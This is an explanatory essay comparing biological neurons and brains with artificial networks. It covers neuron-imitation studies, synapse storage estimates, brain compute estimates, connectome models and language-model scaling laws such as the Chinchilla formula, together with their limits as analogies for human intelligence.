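Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, measured a neuron's complexity by the size of the artificial network needed to imitate it. The neuron was a detailed computer simulation of a large cell from the rat's cortex.

1. They sent random spikes to synapses all over the simulated dendrites and recorded the cell's voltage and spikes in every millisecond.
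2. They trained an artificial network to predict the voltage and the spikes from the same input.
3. They varied the size and design of the network until its predictions were accurate.

A network with one hidden unit was enough to predict the spikes of a textbook neuron, which adds up its inputs and spikes at a threshold. Predicting the spikes of the detailed neuron took a network with seven layers of 128 units. Given a random millisecond with a spike and a random one without, the larger network assigns a higher spike probability to the one with the spike 99.1% of the time.

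Most of the depth came from NMDA receptors, which sit at many excitatory synapses. They pass much more current when the local voltage is already raised, so a synapse has more effect when its neighbours on the same branch are active. The current also lasts for tens of milliseconds, so a branch can combine signals that arrive at different times. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed these receptors from the simulation, a network with one hidden layer imitated the neuron equally well. A network with four hidden units could imitate a single simulated branch with nine NMDA synapses. One of those units responded most when the synapses became active in order from the tip of the branch towards the cell body.

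Seven layers of 128 units make 896 artificial neurons. ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, from the researchers' institute in Jerusalem, gives a range of 600–900. A forum post, *It takes 5 layers and 1000 artificial neurons* (St Jules, 2021), rounds the number to 1,000.

Beniaguev and colleagues call their result an upper bound, because a different kind of network might predict the neuron's spikes with fewer units. Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues found one in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023). Their model neuron has internal variables that fade at different speeds, as voltage and calcium do in a real cell, so it can remember recent input. The table shows how many parameters each type of network needed to predict the simulated neuron's spikes about equally well.

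| Imitating network | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Seven-layer network | about 10 million |
| Standard network with memory (LSTM) | 266,000 |
| Expressive Leaky Memory neuron | 53,000 |
| The same, with inputs grouped into branches | 8,000 |

The smallest version needed only one hidden layer and about 1,250 times fewer parameters than the original seven-layer network. The number of layers needed therefore depends on the model as well as the cell. The seven-layer network had no memory, so it probably used some of its layers to work out the neuron's current state from past input. The cell still does more than add up its inputs, since predictions became much worse when Spieler and colleagues removed the hidden layer.

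These experiments show how hard it is to imitate a neuron's response to random spikes, but they do not show that a living brain uses all of that complexity.

### What human dendrites add

Some evidence suggests that human neurons are more complex than rodent neurons. Gidon et al. (2020), in *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons*, recorded from dendrites in human brain tissue kept alive outside the body. They found calcium spikes that were largest when the input just reached the threshold and smaller when the input was stronger.

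This could let a dendrite respond to either of two inputs alone but not to both together, a rule called XOR. An artificial neuron with weights *a* and *b* and threshold *t* cannot follow this rule. It has to stay silent without input, so *t* is at least 0, and it has to respond to each input alone, so *a* and *b* are both greater than *t*. But then *a* + *b* is also greater than *t*, so the neuron responds to both inputs together. In the human dendrite, one input can trigger a large calcium spike, while two together exceed the strength that produces the largest spike, so the spike is smaller.

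Researchers showed in a computer model based on their recordings that the dendrites of a single human neuron can compute XOR, according to Medical Xpress (2020). This saves only a few units, because two artificial neurons feeding a third can also compute XOR. Matthew Larkum, one of the researchers, said that almost nothing was known about such dendrites in other species, so they might not be unique to humans, ECN Berlin reports.

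Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues, in *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, compared 12 simulated human neurons with 12 simulated rat neurons. They kept the imitating network the same size, with three layers, and measured how well it did. The worse its predictions, the more complex they judged the neuron to be. Their index is

½ log₁₀ [1000 × (1 − *A*)],

where *A* is the accuracy measure that was 99.1% in the earlier study. The index is 0 when *A* is 99.9% and 1 when *A* is 90%. Human neurons averaged 0.38 and rat neurons 0.22. Working backwards, these averages correspond to accuracies of about 99.4% and 99.7%. The network therefore made about twice as much error on human neurons, which does not mean that a human neuron computes twice as much.

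The total surface area of a neuron's dendrites explained 74% of the variation in the index. *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex* reports that neurons in the upper layers of the human cortex have an average of 11.6 millimetres of dendrite, compared with 5.5 in rodents. Synapses also contributed to the human neurons' advantage, which shrank but did not disappear when Aizenbud and colleagues gave every simulated neuron rat synapses.

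The university's press release, AlphaGalileo's *The Secret of Human Intelligence*, presents the finding as a challenge to the view that intelligence comes mainly from the number of neurons and their connections. It also says that human neurons are more complex than those of "other mammals", but the preprint compares them only with rats. Rats also have far fewer cortical neurons than people, so the comparison cannot show whether people are more intelligent because their neurons are more complex or because they have more of them. Measurements on apes and elephants would help more. If gorilla neurons were as complex as human ones, neuron complexity could not explain why people are more intelligent than gorillas.

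### More neurons or more complex ones

If neurons vary in complexity, a brain can improve by having more of them or more complex ones. Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026), in *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, built networks from the model neuron described above and varied the number of neurons and their complexity. They tested the networks on adding two spoken digits and on predicting the next character in Wikipedia text.

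Adding neurons helped, and so did making each neuron more complex. With the total number of parameters fixed, however, a balanced design did better than either very many simple neurons or a few complicated ones. Quadrupling the number of parameters in the text task changed the best design from 512 neurons with 15 memory variables each to 1,024 neurons with 25 each. The proposed explanation is that parameters are wasted when neurons are too simple to approximate their signals well, and when additional neurons increasingly repeat what others already carry.

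If the same holds in brains, neuron counts are most informative when comparing animals whose neurons are similar, such as primates. A brain with twice as many neurons could perform worse if each were much simpler. The experiment doesn't show the best balance between number and complexity in real tissue, because networks are limited by their number of parameters, while brains are limited by energy and space.

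The shape of neurons also affects the networks they form. *Of mice and men* reconstructed cortical networks on a computer and found more complex connections in the human networks than in the mouse ones, although human neurons are more widely spaced. Neither the number nor the size of the neurons explained this, and the denser dendrites near the cell body in human neurons seem to matter more.

### How many bits a synapse stores

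Thomas Bartol and colleagues (2015) estimated how much information the strength of a synapse can store by measuring the size of dendritic spines in electron microscope images of a tiny block of rat hippocampus. Dendritic spines are the small bumps on which most excitatory synapses sit. The researchers measured their size because larger spines tend to have stronger synapses.

Sometimes one axon makes two synapses on the same dendrite. Both have received the same spikes and been exposed to similar conditions in the dendrite, so their spines should be the same size if the brain sets synaptic strength precisely. Bartol and colleagues found ten such pairs, and the sizes within a pair typically differed by about 8%. Across all the synapses they measured, the largest spines were about 60 times the size of the smallest.

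With that much precision, the range has room for about 26 distinguishable sizes, each roughly 17% larger than the one before, so a synapse's size can store log₂ 26 = 4.7 bits. In 2024 some of the same researchers reanalysed this region with a different statistical method and got 24 sizes and 4.1–4.6 bits. A 2018 study from the group found 2.7 bits in a neighbouring part of the hippocampus, and 3.7 after the researchers stimulated the synapses to strengthen them. A single figure is therefore unlikely to be right for every synapse in the brain.

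These figures measure how finely the brain can set a synapse's strength, but it may not be able to use all of that precision. Thomas Cover showed in 1965 that a simple threshold neuron with *N* adjustable inputs can learn correct yes-or-no answers for about 2*N* random patterns. That is 2 bits per input, however finely each input can be adjusted. Because synapses often fail to release transmitter, a neuron would also need many spikes to distinguish two strengths that differ by 17%. But a neuron with complicated dendrites can store more than Cover's, and a synapse may hold information in features other than its size.

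If the human cortex has 16 billion neurons with 6,000 synapses each, it has 96 trillion synapses. At 2.7–4.7 bits each, they could hold 32–56 terabytes. The upper figure is about 75,000 times the capacity of the genome, so the genomic bottleneck applies to synapse strengths as well as wiring.

### Memory in glial cells

Synapses may not be the only place the brain stores information. Glial cells called astrocytes wrap fine branches around synapses, and each astrocyte can contact hundreds of thousands of them, according to MIT's *Overlooked cells might explain the human brain’s huge storage capacity*. In *Neuron-Astrocyte Associative Memory* (2023, published in a journal in 2025), Kozachkov, Slotine and Krotov proposed that astrocytes help store memories.

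Kozachkov and colleagues start from the Hopfield network, a model that can recover a whole stored pattern from part of it. The classic version stores patterns in its synapses and can hold about 14 random patterns for every 100 neurons. Kozachkov and colleagues add astrocytes whose branches exchange calcium. Their model stores memories in how easily calcium passes between each pair of branches, which can differ from pair to pair. In this model, capacity grows faster than the number of neurons. If brains worked this way, we would underestimate a large brain's memory by counting its neurons or synapses.

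So far this is a hypothesis about what astrocytes could do. In *Emergent Self-Attention from Astrocyte-Gated Associative Memory Dynamics* (2026), astrocytes instead adjust the strength of connections while a network retrieves a memory. This improved retrieval when the model held many similar memories, but the result also comes from a simulation. An experiment could test Kozachkov and colleagues' proposal by changing how calcium moves within astrocytes without altering the synapses. If memories survived the change, they were probably not stored in the astrocytes.

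Human astrocytes are larger than those of rodents. Nancy Ann Oberheim and colleagues estimated in 2009 that one human astrocyte can cover up to two million synapses, compared with about 120,000 for a rodent astrocyte. If astrocytes store memories, this difference could matter for human intelligence, and a neuron count would not reflect it.

### Converting the cortex into machine units

The table converts the cortex into the units of an artificial network, using the same counts of neurons and synapses.

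| Assumption | Equivalent for the human cortex |
|---|---|
| One neuron is one artificial neuron | 16 billion artificial neurons |
| One neuron is 1,000 artificial neurons | 16 trillion artificial neurons |
| One synapse is one parameter | 96 trillion parameters |
| One neuron is an 8,000-parameter network | 128 trillion parameters |
| One neuron is a 10-million-parameter network | 160,000 trillion parameters |

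The three parameter totals differ by a factor of up to 1,700. The total based on the smallest imitating network is almost the same as the total from counting synapses, but this is partly a coincidence. The simulated neuron had only 1,278 inputs, and imitating one with 6,000 might take a larger network.

The largest total is a misleading measure of memory. Beniaguev and colleagues note that learning would change only the first layer of the imitating network, which corresponds to the synapses. The other layers describe how that type of cell works and stay fixed. Billions of similar neurons could share those fixed weights, so a genome that specifies one type of neuron can give them all the same sophisticated calculation. Complex neurons would then be a form of innate structure that takes very little of the genome to specify.

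Counting synapses instead of neurons also makes the cerebellum seem less important. Nearly all of its 69 billion neurons are granule cells, which have only about 350 billion synapses in total. Its 15 million or so output cells, the Purkinje cells, receive up to about 100,000 inputs each, which adds another 1.5 trillion synapses. By this estimate, the cerebellum has only about 2% as many synapses as the cortex. This may help explain why a woman born without a cerebellum could lead a fairly ordinary life, and why an elephant's enormous cerebellum does not make it exceptionally intelligent.

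Computation is usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation such as multiplying two numbers. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then working for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods to estimate how many FLOP per second (FLOP/s) would be enough to match the brain.

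**The mechanistic method** adds up the computation needed to model the brain's signalling. Carlsmith's summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), assumes that each neuron fires 0.1–1 times a second, that modelling a spike's effect takes 1–100 FLOP at each synapse it reaches, and that modelling when a neuron fires takes 100–1,000,000 FLOP/s. The cortex's 96 trillion synapses would then receive 9.6–96 trillion spikes a second, which would take about 10¹³–10¹⁶ FLOP/s to model. Modelling when the neurons fire adds 1.6 × 10¹² to 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, for a total of about 10¹³ to 2.6 × 10¹⁶. For the whole brain, Carlsmith gives 10¹³–10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He thinks that learning would probably fit within this range, and that glia and electric fields would add little because they act more slowly or less precisely than spikes.

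**The functional method** estimates how much computation a machine needs to do the job of one part of the brain, then scales that up. An image-recognition network needs about 10⁹ FLOP per picture, or 10¹⁰ FLOP/s at a human speed of ten pictures a second. Carlsmith estimates that the visual cortex has 1–10% of the brain's neurons, which is 5–54% of the cortex's. Scaling up by neuron count gives 2 × 10¹⁰ to 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s for the whole cortex, which is much too low because the visual cortex also helps with movement, prediction and learning. Scaling up from networks that imitate the retina gives 10¹⁶–10²⁰ FLOP/s for the whole brain, but Carlsmith gives this estimate little weight because the retina is so specialised.

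**The limit method** bounds the brain's computation by the minimum energy needed to erase information. At body temperature, erasing one bit takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a brain that runs on 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If every operation equivalent to a FLOP erases at least one bit, the brain can't exceed about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. Carlsmith finds related arguments persuasive but does not consider the method conclusive.

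**The communication method** compares how fast signals move around a brain and around a computer. Carlsmith discussed it only briefly and did not check the existing estimates.

A network that imitates a neuron by predicting its behaviour every millisecond uses each parameter about 1,000 times a second. The cortex would therefore need 1.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s with 10 million parameters per neuron, or 1.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s with 8,000. Carlsmith mentions an estimate of about 10²¹ FLOP/s for the whole brain, based on work by Beniaguev and colleagues, but the later, smaller imitating network removes much of the reason to take that estimate seriously.

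Even without the two extreme methods, the estimates for the cortex run from 10¹³ to 1.6 × 10²⁰, a factor of more than ten million. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough for the whole brain, given the right software, and sees less than a 10% chance that it needs more than 10²¹. Depending on the conversion chosen, existing computers can look far more or far less powerful than the brain.

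### What a wiring diagram predicts

John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published a nearly complete wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986. The worm has only 302 neurons, but its behaviour is still hard to predict forty years later. If neurons and synapses were simple, interchangeable parts, a complete wiring diagram should let us predict what a brain will do.

One reason is that the diagram shows where connections are but not how strong they are, and it doesn't always show whether they excite or inhibit. Another is that some signals don't use the connections at all. Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and colleagues (2023) activated neurons in the worm's head one at a time with light and recorded how the others responded, covering more than 23,000 pairs. The responses differed from predictions based on the wiring, partly because of neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that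 can spread from one neuron to others without a synapse, sometimes in less than a second. So even essentially exact counts of the worm's neurons and synapses leave out part of the computation.

A model of the fruit fly brain correctly predicted some neural responses using very simple neurons. Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) simulated more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses of an adult fly's brain. Each model neuron added up its inputs, let the total fade over time and spiked when it reached a threshold. The researchers set the strength of each connection by its number of synapses, and predicted from images which neurons excite and which inhibit. They did not train the model on any task. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted which other neurons respond to sugar and which ones a fly needs to start feeding. They confirmed further predictions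 by activating neurons in live flies.

This is good evidence that wiring can produce a useful response without complicated neurons, at least for a reflex such as extending the mouthparts towards food. It also fits the case for innate structure, since the simulated fly responded correctly without learning anything in the simulation. But the wiring diagram came from an adult fly, so experience might have shaped some of its connections.

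Janne Lappalainen, Srinivas Turaga and colleagues (2024) built a network model of the part of the fly's brain that detects motion. They took the wiring of 64 types of neuron from microscope images but did not know how quickly each type responds or how strong its synapses are. They assumed that all cells of a type share the same properties, which left 734 unknown numbers for about 45,000 neurons. They trained the network to detect motion in videos, adjusting only those numbers. The trained network's activity agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies of real flies, although they had not trained it on any recordings of neurons.

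The researchers had to know what the circuit was for as well as how it was wired. Training played the role in the model that evolution and development presumably play in a fly. The small number of shared properties also fits the idea that a short genome can set up a large circuit.

Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar (2025) explain why such successes may not extend to every circuit. They simulated two networks with identical wiring but different neuron properties, and trained one to reproduce the other's output on a task. Even when it succeeded, its individual neurons often behaved differently from the other network's. Recording from a small subset of neurons removed most of the ambiguity. A complete map of a human brain would therefore need to be paired with recordings, and two people with the same number of neurons, or even the same connections, could think differently.

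Comparing wiring diagrams can also show how much of the wiring is present from the start. Daniel Witvliet, Mei Zhen and colleagues (2021) mapped the brains of eight genetically identical worms, from newborns to adults. The overall layout stayed the same throughout life, but many connections changed with age and differed between individuals. Although the worm's genome could hold the entire wiring list, inheritance seems to fix the overall layout more firmly than the individual connections.

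## What size and data each contribute in artificial networks

Engineers can train artificial networks that differ mainly in size on the same data, an experiment nobody can run on human brains. Their measurements are a large part of why people expect more neurons to mean more intelligence. But the same measurements also show that extra size helps a network little when it has too little data.

### A formula for size and data

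A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. A loss of 2 means the model typically gives the actual next token a probability of about 14% (*e*⁻²).

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss falls smoothly and predictably as engineers add parameters, data or computation. They recommended spending extra computation mainly on size. With ten times the computation, a network should have 5.5 times as many parameters but train on only 1.8 times as much text. Companies then built larger and larger networks, and trained most of them on about 300 billion tokens.

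Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, showed that this advice was wrong. They trained more than 400 networks with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters on 5–500 billion tokens, and fitted the results with the formula

*L* = *E* + *A*/*Nᵅ* + *B*/*Dᵝ*,

where *L* is the loss, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will say next. The second term is the penalty for having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the penalty for having seen a limited amount of text. *A*, *B*, *α* and *β* are numbers that come from fitting the formula to the experiments. Since the penalties add up, making a network larger can't remove the penalty for too little text.

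Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, later found that the published values were off because the fitting program had stopped too early and the original paper had rounded its results. Their corrected values are *E* = 1.82, *A* = 482, *α* = 0.348, *B* = 2,085 and *β* = 0.366. The table applies these values to Gopher, an earlier large model, and Chinchilla, which Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their theory. The two networks took about the same amount of computation to train.

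| Network | Parameters | Training tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.13 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1.97 |

Chinchilla, with a quarter as many parameters as Gopher, also did better on exam questions in 57 subjects, answering 67.6% correctly compared with Gopher's 60.0%. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that they had only these two comparable runs at large scale.

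The best balance between size and text follows from the formula. Training takes about 6*ND* arithmetic operations, because each token uses each parameter about six times. With a fixed budget, doubling the text therefore means halving the network. The best split is the point where a slightly larger network would gain exactly as much as it lost from having less text, which happens when

*αA*/*Nᵅ* = *βB*/*Dᵝ*.

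*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) notes that *α* and *β* are nearly equal. If they are equal, the best ratio of training tokens to parameters, *D*/*N*, is (*B*/*A*)^(1/*α*) for every compute budget. If *α* is 0.35 and *B* is 2.85 times *A*, the ratio is about 20. The values that Hoffmann and colleagues published implied a ratio of about 70, but they trained Chinchilla at 20, which agrees with the corrected values.

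### Why engineers train past the rule

Most engineers no longer follow the rule of 20. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, list the ratios for several well-known models:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 1.7 |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | 20 |
| LLaMA-2 7B (2023) | 7 billion | 286 |
| LLaMA-3 8B (2024) | 8 billion | 1,875 |

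The rule gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but companies also pay every time someone uses the model, and a small model costs less to run. By the corrected formula, training LLaMA-3 8B on so much text left its loss only about 0.05 above the lowest possible with the same computation.

Many recent models also use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-R1 has about 671 billion parameters but activates 37 billion for each token. According to the forum post *How to update if pre-training is dead*, it trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or about 22 per parameter and 400 per active parameter. The post's rough estimate is that the best ratio for such models might be 240 tokens per active parameter. The difference between total and active parameters matters for comparisons with the brain, where only a small fraction of neurons are very active at any moment.

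### A hundred trillion synapses and a lifetime of words

If we treat each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses as a parameter, the brain would need 2 quadrillion tokens under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. A keen reader who has encountered 400 million words by the age of 20 has had one word for every 250,000 synapses. Under the rule, that much text would suit a network of only 20 million parameters.

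The table shows the loss that the corrected formula predicts for networks of different sizes, all trained on 400 million tokens.

| Parameters | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 1.39 | 1.49 | 4.70 |
| 1 billion | 0.36 | 1.49 | 3.66 |
| 100 billion | 0.07 | 1.49 | 3.38 |
| 100 trillion | 0.01 | 1.49 | 3.31 |

Going from 100 billion parameters to 100 trillion lowers the predicted loss by only 0.07, while ten times as much text would lower it by 0.85. The exact numbers are unreliable, because Hoffmann and colleagues never trained a network on so little text or with so many parameters. But in their formula, adding parameters clearly lowers the loss very little once text is scarce.

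Jacob Cannell, who proposed the universal learning machine theory described earlier, concludes that the human brain is already too large for the data it gets in one lifetime. He suggests this is why whales and elephants have neuron counts of roughly the same order of magnitude as ours, despite having far more room for a large brain. He thinks human ancestors evolved a somewhat larger primate brain and a longer childhood to train it, and that language then made the difference. However, the energy neurons use could also have limited the brains of whales and elephants.

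Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, sees the mismatch as a sign that brains and language models solve opposite problems. In 2014 he pointed out that people have about 10¹⁴ synapses but live for only about 10⁹ seconds, which leaves about 100,000 synapses to adjust per second of life. He inferred that we must learn mostly from the senses, because nothing else supplies enough information. A brain has many connections but little experience, so it has to learn as much as possible from each experience, whereas a language model has to fit an enormous amount of text into relatively few connections.

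Hinton used to assume that the brain had the better learning method. In 2023 he told MIT Technology Review that GPT-4 knew hundreds of times more than any one person, with perhaps a hundredth as many connections, so backpropagation might be the better method. His argument is strongest for storing facts. It doesn't show that backpropagation is better at learning from a few examples, which is the brain's strength.

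The essay *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, proposes that people generalise well because they have far more connections than data. Some small networks first memorise their training examples and then, after much more training, suddenly find a general rule, an effect called grokking. Gwern suggests that making very large adjustments after each example could push a huge network out of solutions that only memorise, so that it settles on a general one sooner. Like children, such a learner would forget most details and perform badly for a long time before becoming competent. Engineers could test this by training networks with trillions of parameters for relatively few steps. Gwern rates the idea as unlikely.

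It is doubtful that the rule applies to brains. Engineers use it to divide a fixed amount of computation between network size and training text when they can increase either, but an animal can't choose to have more life experience. The formula doesn't predict that extra parameters do harm. If experience is fixed and synapses use little enough energy, an animal could benefit from many more synapses than the rule recommends. Kaplan and colleagues found that larger networks reach a lower loss than small ones after the same number of tokens, which would help a learner with little data.

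This benefit has a limit. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) describes a version of the formula for when engineers run out of new text. In this version, parameters beyond the number that suits the available text count for less and less, as do repeated passes over the same text.

The rule's numbers also come from one kind of network learning to predict text. Besiroglu and colleagues mention research in which better text lowered the ideal number of tokens per parameter, and a child's experience may be better training material than a random web page. The result also depends on what we count as a token. If each byte that LeCun assumes a child receives through the optic nerves counts as one, a four-year-old has more than half of the 2 quadrillion. Gwern thinks such raw counts mean little, because an image holds only as much information as a few hundred or a few thousand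 tokens. At 300 tokens an image and ten images a second, a person would take in about 1.3 trillion tokens by the age of 20, still about 1,600 times too few.

The networks trained on transcripts from 20 families give a little direct evidence that extra size helps even when text is very scarce. The larger GPT-2 had 44 parameters for every token, although the rule recommends more tokens than parameters. It scored 67% on grammar, compared with 63% for a version a third of its size. But nobody has trained a network with 250,000 parameters for every token and published a comparison with smaller ones, so the brain's ratio remains untested.

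Gwern also notes that primates, elephants, whales and the cleverest birds tend to have long childhoods. If larger networks learn more from each example, animals with larger brains should need less time to grow up, but they generally need more. This seems to favour Cannell's account, in which a larger brain needs more data to be worth having. Long childhoods could also have other causes, such as the time it takes to grow a large body.

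### Whether AI progress comes from size

AI models have improved greatly since 2020, and many of them have also been very large. To see whether size explains the improvement, we need cases where ability did not rise with size.

GPT-5 very likely took less computation to train than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released a few months earlier, although it was better at many useful tasks. This comparison comes from *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development. Its figures are estimates because OpenAI doesn't publish its models' training compute.

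Engineers train a language model in two stages. In pre-training, it learns to predict a very large amount of text. In post-training, it practises skills, often by trying to solve problems and receiving a reward for correct answers. Until recently, pre-training typically used about 100 times as much computation as post-training. In 2024, researchers found ways to use post-training to teach models to reason through problems step by step. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these techniques let a model reach the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training computation.

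Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, believes OpenAI judged GPT-4.5 worse at programming than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic.

These cases show that a smaller model can beat a larger one, but they were not fair tests of size. OpenAI did not have time to apply its new post-training methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, because doing so required more experiments and more high-quality data. GPT-5 therefore beat a larger model that had not received the same training. Epoch AI also counts only the final training run, while OpenAI's spending on computation for research, including experiments, probably rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

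Training methods also improve steadily. Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months since 2012. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that open models small enough to run on a personal computer trail the best models by less than a year. Small models could not catch up with last year's large ones if ability depended only on size. But some small models learn partly from the output of larger ones, so part of their ability comes from the computation used to train those larger models.

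The gains from better methods may also depend on scale. Hans Gundlach, Neil Thompson and colleagues argued in 2025 that much of the measured improvement came from replacing an older design with the transformer, and that the transformer's advantage grows with more computation. In small experiments, they could reproduce only a small part of the total improvement.

Other evidence also suggests that increasing scale still improves models. In 2024 Meta released eight Llama 3 text models within eight months, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The methods changed little, so differences between the models mostly reflect size and computation. The newsletter writer tmychow used these models in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* to estimate how much better GPT-4.5 should be than GPT-4, which had about a tenth of its pre-training computation. GPT-4.5 was at least as good as the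 trend predicted, though two more years of research would have helped it.

In 2025, Epoch AI expected companies to return to larger training runs once post-training grew too large to expand cheaply. It also warned that shortages of good data could prevent this.

The corrected formula predicts that if engineers always choose the best balance of size and text, each tenfold increase in computation removes about a third of the remaining loss above the floor *E*, so the gains shrink. A lower loss doesn't improve every skill, and Van Duijn and colleagues describe a few tasks on which larger models did worse. In one, the examples showed only good bets that won and bad bets that lost, and the larger models then judged new bets by their outcomes instead of their odds.

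### Whether larger networks become more like brains

If size made networks more humanlike, their internal activity might also become more like a brain's. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024) tested this for vision in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*. They trained more than 600 networks to recognise pictures, varying the design, the number of parameters and the number of images. They then scored how well each network's activity predicted recordings from four visual areas in monkeys, and how closely its mistakes resembled those of primates, with 1 as the best possible match.

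They fitted the results with two formulas:

- Match to mistakes: *S* = 1 − 1.4*C*^(−0.06)
- Match to brain activity: *S* = 0.48 − 0.55*C*^(−0.16)

Here *C* is the training computation, in units of 10¹³ FLOP. According to the first formula, a large enough network would make the same mistakes as a primate, but according to the second, no amount of computation would raise the match with brain activity above 0.48. The table shows the formulas' results for three amounts of training.

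| Training computation | Match to mistakes | Match to brain activity |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ FLOP | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| 10²² FLOP | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 0.73 | 0.47 |

The match to mistakes also improves very slowly. Reaching 0.9 would take about 10³² FLOP, at least 100,000 times as much as the largest training runs so far. Gokce and Schrimpf warn that their curves may not hold far beyond the sizes they tested.

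Adding images helped more than adding parameters. For the best overall match, the number of images should grow as *C*^0.7 and the number of parameters as *C*^0.3, where *C* is the amount of computation. With ten times the computation, a network should therefore train on five times as many images and have twice as many parameters. Built-in structure mattered most when images were scarce. Convolutional networks matched the brain fairly well even before training, while transformers started lower and needed many more images to catch up. Training on more data improved the match most for later visual areas and behaviour, and least for the earliest areas. The match had the same upper limit when networks were trained without labels.

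The ceiling applies to these designs, trained on these collections of photographs, and does not show that brains work in a way no network could copy. Gokce and Schrimpf suggest that networks trained partly on brain recordings, or built with more biological detail, might exceed the ceiling.

Studies of language give a less consistent picture. Raugel, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path*, compared eight language models with brain recordings from three people who each listened to ten hours of audiobooks. The recordings were made with magnetoencephalography, which measures the magnetic fields of brain activity many times a second. The models, from the Pythia family, had 14 million to 12 billion parameters and were trained on the same text in the same way. Larger models matched the recordings better, roughly in proportion to the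 logarithm of their size, but the gains levelled off among the largest.

The order of processing also matched the brain's more closely in larger networks. In the largest network, early layers corresponded to the brain's early responses to a word and deep layers to later ones, with a correlation of 0.96. In the smallest, the correlation was 0.44, which could have been due to chance. Giving a single model more of the preceding story had a similar effect to increasing size.

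In *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding*, Oota, Rowtula and colleagues (2026) compared language models of 1–14 billion parameters with functional MRI scans of nine people listening to stories. Models of 3 billion parameters predicted the scans as well as models of 14 billion, while models of 1–1.5 billion did clearly worse. Storing the parameters less precisely or deleting 10–25% of them usually made little difference to the predictions, but it made the models worse at grammar and at following a text. A model can therefore lose some of its command of language and still predict the scans about as well. For this reason, the result doesn't show that human language needs only 3 billion synapses, because the scans may be too coarse to show what a larger model adds.

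Part of the advantage of larger models could come from how researchers compare them with the brain. Each layer of a larger model usually produces more numbers per word, which gives researchers more variables for predicting brain activity. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes a study that controlled for this by comparing trained models with untrained ones of the same shape, and the benefit of size shrank or even reversed. Raugel and colleagues partly avoided the problem by reducing every network's output to 50 numbers. Size still helped in their study, though only up to a point.

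*Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) is evidence against a ceiling. Across 594 vision models and 36 language models, it reports that the match with the brain kept rising even as models approached the top score on standard tests. However, these models differed in design and training as well as ability, whereas Gokce and Schrimpf controlled the training and the Pythia models differed only in size. The controlled studies are therefore better evidence about the effect of size, and they mostly show gains that level off.

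### From networks to species and people

The Pythia models isolate the effect of size because the same engineers built them with the same design and the same text, changing only the number of parameters. No two animal species differ only in size. People have more cortical neurons than gorillas, but they also have a longer childhood, language, and adults who teach them. The gains from adding parameters to a network show that size can improve ability, which is hard to show by comparing animals. They don't show how much of the difference between people and gorillas comes from size.

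In the formula, doubling the number of parameters removes about 21% of the size penalty. This is a worthwhile gain for a network like Gopher or Chinchilla, but it barely helps one whose loss comes mainly from a lack of data. If brains learned as language models do, doubling the cortex would therefore have helped our ancestors very little, unless their brains could also get more from each experience. But people evidently learn much more from each word than these networks do, so the gain for a brain is unknown.

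A small gain could still have large consequences. Some abilities seem to appear suddenly once a language model passes a certain size. Van Duijn and colleagues describe research attributing many of these jumps to how researchers score the test. Suppose a task has ten steps. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will complete the whole task 11% of the time, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete it 60% of the time. The skill has improved gradually, but a test that only counts finished tasks makes the improvement look sudden. Similarly, an ape that usually fails at step seven of making a tool may be closer to a person than its unfinished tools suggest. Moderate differences in neuron number could then produce large differences in what species achieve, especially if each generation builds on what the last one finished.

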